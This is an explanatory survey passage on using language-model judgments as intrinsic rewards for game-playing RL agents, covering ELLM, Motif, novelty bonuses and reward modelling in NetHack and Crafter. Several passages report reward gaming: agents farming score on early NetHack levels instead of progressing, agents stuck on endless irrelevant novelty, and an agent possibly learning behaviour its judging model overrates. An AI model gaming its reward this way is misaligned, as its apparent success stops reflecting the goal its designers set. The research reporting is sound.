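# Language-model judgments as intrinsic reward for game-playing agents

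## Sparse rewards, intrinsic rewards and the games used as tests

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. This often fails in large games because the program earns the task's reward too rarely to learn from it. A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the designer adds to the task's own reward to guide exploration. Since the early 1990s designers have mostly computed intrinsic rewards from measures of novelty or surprise. Since 2023 several research groups have instead derived them from the judgments of a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of human writing. The language model suggests goals, compares events or picks out tasks, and a separate, much smaller agent uses these judgments to learn to play the game.

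### Learning from reward

Much of this research uses NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In one small task from the game, a hero starts on the first level of a dungeon and has to find the staircase down. The program controlling the hero is the agent. At every step it receives an observation, consisting of a map of what the hero can see, the hero's health and other statistics, and sometimes a line of text such as "This door is locked." It then takes an action, such as a step west or a kick. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action based on an observation, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one game, from the start to the hero's death or a time limit.

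The environment also gives a task reward, called the extrinsic reward. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) describes a system that rewards an agent for events that a language model prefers. In its version of the staircase task, the extrinsic reward is 50 when the agent enters the second level and 0 before that. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 that is 100 steps away adds 50 × 0.99^100, or about 18, to the return. At 1,000 steps away, it adds about 0.002.

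Two standard algorithms recur below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) plays a batch of games with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much the policy changes at each update. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the return from each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Both depend on some actions leading to more reward than others.

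### Why rare rewards defeat random play

A sparse reward removes that difference. Suppose the staircase lies behind an obstacle, and the hero can get past it only by taking ten particular actions in a row, with 20 to choose from at each step. Under random play the chance of success is (1/20)^10, about 1 in 10 trillion. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), who turned the game into a research platform in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, trained their agents for a billion steps. That is enough for 100 million separate ten-action attempts, so the chance of even one success in the whole run would be about 1 in 100,000. Until the first success, every episode returns zero and every action looks equally good.

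The calculation overstates the difficulty of most real games, which allow detours and offer more than one route. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards, a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. That is often enough to start learning. But rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and each step multiplies the number of possible action sequences.

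An agent is extremely unlikely to win NetHack by this kind of luck. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, notes that a win is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's own score, which rises as the hero kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper into the dungeon. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language-model agents, the main NetHack reward is still the change in score from one step to the next.

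The score is easier to learn from, but an agent can raise it without getting closer to winning. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a NetHack competition at NeurIPS 2021 stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters instead of pursuing the goal. The score has no upper limit, and an agent can keep raising it without leaving the first level, so *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) rewards the agent for uncovering new parts of the map instead. Küttler and colleagues had already noted that expert players can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible. They still recommended the score as a measure of incremental progress, but doubted that maximizing it would ever solve the game.

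### Novelty bonuses

An intrinsic reward needs no hand-picked milestones. In the usual arrangement, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write out as a formula, the agent learns from a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. The intrinsic reward is most often a novelty bonus, which the agent receives for reaching states it has rarely seen or predicts badly.

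The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. On the *n*th visit the agent receives 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.01 or 0.1 on the hundredth. This works when the states are few enough to list. In NetHack the exact same screen almost never recurs, so nearly every count is one and the bonus gives the agent no guidance.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, produces a novelty signal similar to a visit count without counting visits. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second trains on the observations the agent has collected to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data,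 so the agent earns a larger bonus in an unfamiliar hall than in a familiar corridor.

On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO with RND averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall!, an Atari game with still rarer rewards, PPO with RND found no positive reward. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also describes a limit within Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by passing doors that would reward it immediately. RND gave too little reward for saving a key. It handled local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but failed when decisions had to be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

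### Endless irrelevant novelty

Bonuses of this kind have a well-known weakness. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it fails to predict its next observation, and it comes across a television showing white noise. No amount of training can make the next frame predictable, so the reward never runs out. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic* that the agent gets stuck there because raw prediction error doesn't distinguish what the agent has not yet learned from what no agent could learn.

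The problem has also occurred in real experiments. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes another group's maze experiment, in which an agent with an extra action that changed the channel on a television learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent on prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge and found that it kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would end up on. Dharna and colleagues collected another case, in which an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for every screen unlike those it had stored. It left the starting room promptly, then stayed in a corner of the first town where water, flowers and passers-by were moving. Its designer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as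 new.

RND was meant to avoid the trap, since its random network gives a fixed output for each observation, which the agent can in principle learn to predict. But every frame of static is still new to the agent. Hou and colleagues gave the agent in a simple driving task an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. RND's coverage of the possible states fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. They ran only five seeds and results varied widely between runs, but coverage fell for all seven methods they tested, in one case from 91% to 13%. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent that pursued a given goal. Task success fell only modestly in that study, by about 11% with RND and 8% without it.

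Hou and colleagues reward the agent for improving its predictions, which is impossible with static. Bhaskara and Wang subtract an estimate of the prediction error that will remain however long training lasts. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) replace training on intrinsic reward during exploration with a tree search that keeps returning to its most promising states. Their method needed about a tenth of the game steps of standard methods on hard exploration games, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

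In a large game, novelty that doesn't help the agent is a bigger problem than the noise discussed so far. An agent in a house can keep rearranging the furniture indefinitely, and each arrangement is new, perfectly predictable once seen, and useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. Its system, ELLM, rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. NetHack has another form of the problem, since nearly everything in it is new. For this reason, Küttler and colleagues judged novelty-seeking "likely insufficient" for the game, and their results with RND were mixed. On the staircase task, RND raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points for a monk and 16 for a valkyrie, but lowered it by 13 for a wizard. When Klissarov and colleagues moved the reward down to the third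 or fourth level, RND's success rate was zero.

### Human writing as a guide

A person new to NetHack, by contrast, picks up a key because keys open doors, before any reward has confirmed that the key is useful. Du and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Dubey and others in which people explored a video game much worse when its objects were made unrecognizable.

Much of this common sense exists in writing. Klissarov and colleagues aim to give agents the knowledge "humanity has recorded on the Internet", which a language model absorbs in training and can apply when asked about a particular event. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a system that chooses what an agent should practise, similarly relies on the fact that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. The language model only has to recognize that opening a locked door is more promising than bumping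 into a wall. The reinforcement learning algorithm works out which keystrokes move the hero.

### The games

NetHack suits this approach unusually well. The game generates a new dungeon for each episode, with over 50 levels between the hero and the amulet at the bottom, so an agent cannot memorize a route. A player has 93 actions and may meet more than 580 types of monster and 450 types of item. Death is permanent, and an expert usually needs tens of thousands of turns to win. The game also describes events in plain English. Klissarov and colleagues report that about 10% to 20% of screens contain a message, and they use these messages as captions that the language model can judge in place of the screen. Players have written a comprehensive wiki and many guides, so the web text used to train a language model probably includes a good deal of advice about the game.

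*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a smaller and faster game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of forests, lakes and caves. The player has 17 actions and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while working through 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The player receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also gains 0.1 for each health point recovered and loses 0.1 for each health point lost.

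Human experts scored 50.5% on Hafner's summary metric, a geometric mean that gives weight to the rarer achievements. An agent trained on RND alone, with no task reward, found almost none of the achievement tree and scored 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random play. Crafter gives the agent images but no text messages, so a language model can judge play only if the researcher supplies captions. This is easy because the simulator's internal state can be inspected. The ELLM and OMNI experiments also changed the game's rules in different ways, so their Crafter results are not comparable with Hafner's or with each other.

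Three other environments appear less often. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms in which the agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball". Housekeep is a robot simulator in which the agent rearranges household objects, using common sense about where they belong. AI2-THOR simulates indoor scenes in near-photographic 3D, and OMNI uses one of its kitchens.

### Three forms of judgment

The systems use the language model in different ways. In ELLM it suggests goals and in Motif it makes comparisons, and both systems turn its answers into an intrinsic reward. In OMNI it judges which tasks are worth learning, which changes how often the agent practises each task but not the reward for success. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for completing the assigned task, whether or not the model judges that task interesting. The distinction between choosing tasks and setting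 rewards is less clear in their AI2-THOR experiment, where GPT-4 invents the tasks and also writes the code that checks whether the agent has completed them.

| Form of judgment | Question to the language model | What the answer changes | System and its tests | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested goals | What should the agent do here? | The reward: the agent earns more when it does something close to a suggestion | ELLM: Crafter, Housekeep | DQN |
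| Compared events | Which of these two events is better? | The reward: the agent earns more for events of the preferred kind | Motif: NetHack | PPO |
| Selected tasks | Which tasks are interesting to learn next? | The choice of tasks to practise | OMNI: Crafter, BabyAI, AI2-THOR | PPO |

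## Rewarding the agent for goals a language model suggests

An ELLM agent spends its first few million steps in pretraining, where it gets no task reward, only an intrinsic reward for doing what a language model suggests. It then starts on an actual task with some useful behaviour already in its policy. Du and colleagues compare this method with pretraining on novelty bonuses.

### How ELLM computes the reward

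At every step of the game, ELLM goes through the same sequence:

1. A captioning program describes the current state in text. In Crafter it lists the kinds of object in view, the object the agent is facing, the inventory and any health statistic that is below its maximum.
2. The language model receives this caption, a list of possible verbs such as "chop" and "drink", and the question "What do you do?" It answers with a short list of goals.
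3. ELLM deletes the goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode. Without this filter, agents keep repeating a few easy goals.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioning program describes the transition, for example as "chop tree".
5. SentenceBERT, a small language model for comparing sentences, turns the transition caption and each remaining goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
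6. ELLM measures how similar the caption is to each goal. The agent receives the highest of these similarities as its reward, provided it is above a threshold.

The measure is cosine similarity. If *c* is the transition caption, *g* a goal and *E* the embedding, then

sim(*c*, *g*) = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*g*) / (‖*E*(*c*)‖ ‖*E*(*g*)‖)

This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. With *k* remaining goals and a threshold *T*, the reward is

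*r* = max sim(*c*, *g*ᵢ) over *i* = 1, …, *k*, if this maximum is above *T*, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is facing a patch of grass, with water, a cow and a diamond in view and a plant in its inventory. The language model suggests "drink water", "chop grass", "attack cow" and "place plant". The agent already drank earlier in the episode, so ELLM deletes "drink water". The agent chops the grass, and the transition caption, "chop grass", matches a remaining goal word for word, so the similarity and the reward are both 1. Chopping grass earns nothing more until the next episode. If the agent had tried to eat the grass instead, the caption "eat grass" would have been only partly similar to "chop grass", and with a threshold of 0.99 the reward would have been 0.

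### What makes a goal worth suggesting

Designers of goal-seeking agents usually write the list of goals by hand, along with a separate test of success for each. ELLM takes its goals from a language model and tests them all with the same similarity measure. Du and colleagues wanted the goals to be diverse, because a later task is then more likely to resemble something the agent has practised. They also wanted goals that make sense to a person, such as chopping a tree or drinking water, rather than drinking a tree or walking into lava. Finally, the goals should fit the context, so "chop tree" should come up only when a tree is in view. A language model could suggest diverse, sensible goals without knowing the current scene, but it needs the state caption to fit them to the context.

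In Crafter, the goals were suggested by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. About 65% of its suggestions were sensible and achievable at that moment. Another 14% didn't fit the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe, and 16% made little sense, such as "mine grass". The remaining 5% were impossible under the game's rules, though most of these, like building a house, would have been reasonable in another game. Some of the nonsensical goals earned the agent reward.

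Codex generated its goals as free text. For Housekeep, Du and colleagues instead used yes/no questions about whether the agent should store a given object in a given place. ELLM accepts a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". Free text suits a game whose possible goals nobody has listed. Yes/no questions require such a list, but the model evaluates every goal on it, so it can't leave out a good goal, although it may still reject one. The answers are also easy to store and reuse.

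Du and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned agent, which receives an embedding of the current suggestions as part of its input, and a goal-free agent, which earns the same rewards without seeing the suggestions. Seeing them made little difference during pretraining in Crafter, perhaps because the goal-free agent could infer the likely goals from the scene. The goal-conditioned agent also has to learn what the goals mean before it can use them. Its advantage is that a researcher can later give it instructions.

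### Results in Crafter

Du and colleagues used a modified version of Crafter and trained each method with five random seeds. They counted how many of the game's 22 achievements an agent unlocked per episode during pretraining. ELLM agents unlocked about 6. An "oracle" agent with hand-coded rewards for every sensible goal unlocked about 9, while RND and two other novelty-based methods stayed below 3.

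One of these, called Novelty, is the most informative comparison. It rewards any combination of verb and noun the first time the agent performs it in an episode, including "drink tree" when the agent is in front of a tree. Like ELLM, it has a vocabulary of goals and a rule against repetition, but it does not favor goals that make sense. Those two shared features alone cannot explain why ELLM did twice as well.

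Du and colleagues next tested whether the pretrained agents would learn new tasks faster. The seven tasks were placing a crafting table, attacking a cow, making a wooden sword, mining stone, chopping four trees in succession, collecting water and then chopping grass, and planting two plants in a row. They first tried fine-tuning, continuing to train the same network on the new task's reward. This worked badly after every kind of pretraining, including the oracle's. Agents often stopped moving around and interacting with objects soon after fine-tuning began.

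Du and colleagues suspect that the change in rewards caused this. During pretraining the DQN agent earned a reward for many small successes, so it learned to estimate a high return for walking up to a tree and chopping it. A new task may give no reward until the agent completes it. When the agent repeats the actions that used to earn rewards, it receives nothing and lowers its estimates for those actions, even though it will need them for the new task. Lower learning rates, frozen network layers and rescaled rewards reduced the problem, but the agents learned more slowly or ended up performing worse than agents trained from scratch.

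Du and colleagues got better results with a method they call guided exploration. A DQN agent normally explores by taking some of its actions at random. They trained a new network for each task, but took half of these exploratory actions from the frozen pretrained policy. The new agent could benefit from the old one's behaviour without inheriting its estimates of future reward.

With guided exploration, ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks, and its goal-conditioned version did best on average. Du and colleagues gave that version the sequence of subgoals for each task, but the goal-free version also had some success on every task without this help. Results varied a lot between tasks and between seeds. During pretraining, ELLM agents had usually learned to place tables and attack cows but not to make wooden swords, so progress on the sword task depended on how soon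 each agent made one by chance. Every method failed to mine stone until the researchers added rewards for the intermediate steps.

### Results in Housekeep

A Crafter agent can choose "chop tree" as a single action. In Housekeep the agent has to move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up and put down objects. Du and colleagues used four scenes, each a single room with five misplaced objects. The agent succeeds when it puts an object where people in an earlier survey thought it belonged. The labelling model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It judged every pairing of an object with a possible place, with the following accuracy:

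| Task | Misplaced objects | Correct places accepted | Wrong places rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Pack of Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

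On three of the four tasks, ELLM agents placed more objects correctly during pretraining than the novelty-based agents did. Their success was much higher on Tasks 1 and 2, where the model accepted most of the correct places. Four tasks are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern makes sense because each object has only a few correct places, and the agent gets no reward for using one that the model has rejected.

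A model with a high figure in the last column can still suggest many bad placements, because there are many more wrong places than correct ones. In a room with 10 correct pairings and 100 wrong ones, a model that rejects 90% of the wrong ones suggests 10 bad placements. Some of the model's placements that the survey's answers counted as wrong were also debatable, such as putting the vase on the living-room table.

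Fine-tuning worked in Housekeep, probably because the placements the model suggested were similar to those the task rewarded. ELLM matched or beat the other methods with both fine-tuning and guided exploration, though the novelty-based methods came closer to it with guided exploration. Goal-conditioned agents got worse for a while when fine-tuning began. ELLM embeds all the current goals as a single string, so changing one goal changes the whole input, and the agent has to learn what the new input means.

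### Goals the model never suggests

The agent may never learn an important skill if the language model fails to suggest it, which is a more serious problem than the time a bad suggestion can waste. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so an agent that made one by chance received no reward for it. The pickaxe and the ten achievements that depend on it, including everything that requires stone, coal or iron, make up half of the 22 achievements in Crafter.

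Du and colleagues proposed adding a novelty bonus, telling the language model what the agent has already achieved, putting knowledge of the game into the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the game. Later systems have tried versions of most of these remedies.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) takes goals from the agent's own behaviour. Its system, LMA3, plays a text-based cooking game. After each episode, ChatGPT reads a record of it and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to. These become goals for later episodes. If an agent made a pickaxe by accident, a system like this could make that a goal, even if the model would never have suggested it. ChatGPT also combines two to four goals the agent has mastered into a more ambitious one, such as serving a meal of roasted potato and fried apple.

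LMA3 produced about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. Its agents learned to achieve nearly all of 69 other goals that the researchers had written and hidden from the agents. However, the kitchen was identical in every episode, and each agent stored the shortest sequence of actions that had achieved each goal. The experiment therefore shows that the goals were varied, but not that an agent could learn to achieve them if the kitchen changed between episodes.

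A more recent approach is to tell the model where the agent is weak. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that plays commercial 3D games. A Gemini model sets the agent tasks that should be achievable from the current state. The model also receives evaluation results, so it can set more practice on skills the agent lacks. In the survival game ASKA, the agent at first had trouble with an unfamiliar crafting menu, but learned to use it after the model focused its tasks on this skill.

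In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a prompt for Crafter that lists every achievement and the materials and tools each item requires. This should prevent the pickaxe problem, but it works only in a game whose important goals somebody already knows.

### Doing without captions

ELLM can reward only what its captions can express. For example, its captions cannot describe two plants as in a row, so pretraining could not have taught the agent to plant them that way. The captions also depend on the simulator's internal data, which commercial games rarely make available. Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. ELLM still worked reasonably well with this captioner, but the captioner's errors gave the agent some false rewards. Besides the screen, the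 captioner still used the simulator's data on the inventory and nearby objects.

A transition caption also covers only a single step. In LMA3, ChatGPT instead judges the record of the whole episode, so the agent can pursue a goal that no single step could show, like bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. Colas and colleagues compared ChatGPT's judgments with human ones on 100 episodes and found that it missed 9% of real successes and wrongly accepted 9% of failures. They avoided the captioning problem by choosing a game already written in text.

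In *SIMA 2*, Gemini watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring requires neither captions nor access to the game's internal data. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, and after several rounds of training it succeeded on all of them. The same model provided both these scores and the training reward, so the agent may partly have learned behaviour that the model overrates. But the agent also got much further through the game when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour. Unlike an ELLM agent, it had already learned from human play in other games.

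*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to propose tasks and judge attempts. The model describes the frames of an attempt without reference to the task, then uses this description and the last eight frames to decide whether the agent succeeded. The agent gets up to five attempts at each task, and the system keeps only the tasks the agent appears to have completed. This removes most impossible tasks, but also useful ones that the agent can't do yet.

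*SCALAR* (2026) replaces the similarity measure with code. For each skill in Craftax, a faster reimplementation and extension of Crafter, a language model writes a program that calculates the reward from changes in the inventory and other game variables. The program can distinguish a stone pickaxe from a stone sword exactly, while a comparison of embeddings may confuse them. But the model needs the game's definitions to write the program, so this approach depends even more on access to the simulator.

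### The cost of asking at every step

Each query to OpenAI took about 0.02 seconds. Querying at every step of a 5-million-step run would have added 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided most of that time and expense by storing the answers and reusing them. Their Crafter captions mention which kinds of object are in view but not how many there are or where, so the same captions recur often. More detailed captions would repeat less often, so stored answers would replace fewer queries. LMA3, which sends the model a full record of each episode, cost about $240 per run. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a neural network to generalize would take a hundred times as many episodes and cost over $22,000.

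*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) gets more training from each of the language model's answers. Its system still queries the model for goals at every step, but it also trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, so that the agent can practise pursuing the suggested goals in simulated play. The system calculates the reward for each goal with RND, so a goal earns less as it becomes familiar.

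Qi and colleagues removed almost all the queries. In their system, SGRL, a language model writes a program that takes a description of the current state and returns the three most important goals. The program then runs on its own, and the model adjusts the priorities only every 2 million steps. SGRL also gives the goals to the policy as input instead of using them as a source of reward, so the agent learns from the game's own reward. A second language model decides which actions are relevant to each goal, and the system blocks the others for part of the training.

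They compared SGRL with their own version of ELLM in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. To save time, they had ELLM query a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, only once every 200 steps. After 5 million steps, ELLM scored 28.4% on Crafter's summary metric, against 24.8% for PPO without a language model and 33.8% for SGRL. PPO's results varied by 5.7 points between seeds, so ELLM's lead over PPO is uncertain.

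The difference in speed was much larger. ELLM ran at about 90 steps per second, SGRL at 1,850 and PPO at 13,530, so 5 million steps take ELLM more than 15 hours, SGRL 45 minutes and PPO about 6 minutes. ELLM's advantage therefore matters mainly where the game itself runs slowly. In a fast simulator, PPO could play about 750 million steps in the time ELLM needs for 5 million.

In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) went on to fine-tune a small vision-language model that runs on local hardware. They trained it on 2 million examples, each containing two sets of goals for the same moment in a game, one chosen by an earlier planning program and one less suitable. Fine-tuning raised the agent's score from 26.7% to 34.9%, only slightly above SGRL's 33.8%. Collecting the examples took 90 million steps of play, 18 times as many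 as training the agent. The model still needs a text description along with the image, and the agent still rarely reaches the deepest achievements.

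## Learning a reward from a language model's comparisons of game events

ELLM gives no reward for a useful event that the language model never suggested. Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues built for NetHack, instead takes pairs of events from recorded games and asks a language model which event in each pair is better. A small network learns to predict the answers and then rewards the agent.

The language model makes all its comparisons before the agent starts training. This saves a lot of time in NetHack, where Klissarov and colleagues trained each agent for 2 billion steps. Querying the language model at every step would take about 15 months at 0.02 seconds per query, the speed in the ELLM experiments.

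### Collecting the comparisons

Motif needs a store of observations, but not the accompanying actions or rewards. Klissarov and colleagues collected about 10 million observations from games played by agents learning to raise the score, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. They labelled the pairs with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, without training it further on NetHack. For each pair, the model received only the two observations' messages, without the map or the hero's health.

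The prompt has Llama 2 write out some reasoning before it answers. The model first describes NetHack and the goal of the game. The prompt includes a hint that a good player raises the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down. The model then analyses both messages, compares them, and answers "1", "2" or "None".

A short program extracted the answer from the model's response. If it couldn't find one, it prompted the model again, and it dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. With most prompts, Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 90% of the time. When the two messages were identical, which happened in 5% to 10% of pairs, the program recorded "None" without prompting the model.

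Klissarov and colleagues print two of Llama 2's answers in full. One compares an empty message with "It's solid stone", which appears when the hero bumps into rock. Llama 2 answered "None", since neither message indicates any progress. The other compares "It's solid stone" with a message about a staircase and an orcish helm. Llama 2 chose the second message, because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helm might help in a fight. The staircase actually leads up, so part of the reasoning was wrong, but the choice was still sensible, and Motif keeps only the choice.

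Labelling 100,000 pairs took roughly 72 GPU-hours, or nine hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Klissarov and colleagues estimate that this many pairs would be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

How often each message appears among the pairs can affect whether the agent learns. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, describe ONI, a later system that collects the language model's labels while the agent is training. One version learns from comparisons, like Motif. Its agent failed to learn when they stored each distinct message only once before drawing pairs, but learned normally when they kept the duplicates, as Motif does.

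They suspect the blank message was responsible. Most NetHack screens have no message, so the agent receives the reward for a blank message more often than any other. With about 70,000 distinct messages in the store, only about 1 pair in 35,000 would include the blank one, so the reward model would have very little evidence about how to score it.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The language model compares events in pairs, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a number for each event. Klissarov and colleagues obtain these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons.

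The reward model is a small neural network that reads a message and outputs a number. If it gives two events the rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the labelling model will prefer the first event with probability

*P*₁ = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.2 to "You find a hidden passage." and −0.8 to "You collapse under your load." Then

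*P*₁ = exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(−0.8)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.45) = 0.88

so it predicts that the labelling model will choose the hidden passage 88% of the time.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fits, is

- −ln *P*₁ if the label is "1"
- −ln(1 − *P*₁) if the label is "2"
- −½ [ln *P*₁ + ln(1 − *P*₁)] if the label is "None"

The network's weights change step by step to reduce the average loss over all pairs. In the example, where the rewards differ by 2, the three labels have these effects:

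| Label | Loss | Effect on the difference between the rewards | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" (hidden passage is better) | 0.13 | Widens it | 0.12 |
| "2" (collapsing is better) | 2.13 | Narrows it | 0.88 |
| "None" | 1.13 | Narrows it | 0.38 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which shows how strongly one label pushes the two rewards apart or together. The "push" is larger when the network predicts the label poorly. A "None" label pulls the rewards together until they are equal, where its loss reaches a minimum of 0.69. Zheng and colleagues describe this treatment of "None" as a target of one half for each event.

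These votes determine how far apart the rewards end up. Suppose the labelling model compares the same two events ten times, preferring the first event six times and answering "None" four times. The first event then has eight votes out of ten. The loss is lowest when *P*₁ is 0.8, which requires the rewards to differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the model had preferred the first event all ten times, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and only the other pairs of events and the limits of the network would keep the difference finite.

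Most pairs of messages are compared fewer than ten times. But each message has a single reward, so comparisons of one pair also affect how the network ranks others. If the labelling model prefers opening a door to hitting a wall, and hitting a wall to collapsing, the network will tend to give opening a door a higher reward than collapsing, even if the labelling model never compared the two. Single rewards cannot represent contradictory preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If these three preferences are equally common, the best fit gives all three messages the same reward.

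The network reads a message character by character, so it can also score messages that were not in its training data. After learning from "You kill the newt!", it will probably give a similar reward to the same sentence about another monster. Klissarov and colleagues used 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for validation. They stopped training after ten passes through the data, when the validation loss had levelled off.

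The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. But an agent that received an extra 5 points at every step would behave differently, because it would gain reward simply by staying alive. Klissarov and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation.

### Training the agent

The agent then plays NetHack and learns with PPO. At every step, the reward model scores the current message. Motif sets low scores to zero and reduces the others according to how often the message has appeared in the episode, which gives the intrinsic reward. The agent receives a weighted sum of this reward and the task reward. In some experiments the task reward has zero weight, so the agent learns only from the language model's judgments.

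Unlike the labelling model, the agent sees the map and the hero's statistics as well as the message. PPO ran at about 20,000 steps per second on one GPU and 20 processor cores, so 2 billion steps take a little over a day.

### Why comparing is easier than playing

Klissarov and colleagues based Motif on the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating. A person who has never played NetHack could guess that finding a hidden passage is better than collapsing under a heavy load. To play the game, they would also have to read a map made of symbols, know which key does what, and keep track of thousands of turns. Motif asks the language model only to judge which events are better. The model doesn't need a list of actions, and its comparisons would still make sense if the keys changed.

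Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose the actions in NetHack. It made no progress, though they note that more work on the prompt might have helped. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) later compared using language models to choose actions with using them to provide rewards. They tested both on NetHack, web tasks such as ticking the right boxes on a page, the word-guessing game Wordle, and tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose every action, with worked examples and a chance to criticize its own plans. In the other, smaller open-weight models compared observations, and an agent trained on the resulting reward.

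GPT-4o matched the trained agent on the web tasks, where actions are close to ordinary language, but did much worse in the other three domains. The researchers then tested whether language models could tell the true next observation, or the action that led to it, from a random alternative. The models did relatively poorly on both tests. In the preprint of the same paper, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) also had language models write out the next observation. Their predictions were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model that can't predict what an action will do has little basis for choosing one, but it can still judge whether an outcome is good.

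The comparison was uneven because the language model, unlike the other system, had not practised on the task. When the researchers let it train on the task too, with a similar amount of computation, learning from a reward model was still much more efficient. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these experiments don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would play. Even a language model that played well would have to run at every step, while Motif's small network can reward billions of steps using little computation for each.

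The case for comparisons over other kinds of judgment is less clear. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested three other ways to get a reward from a model:

- asking for a score from 0 to 5
- asking for a program that computes the reward
- measuring the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal

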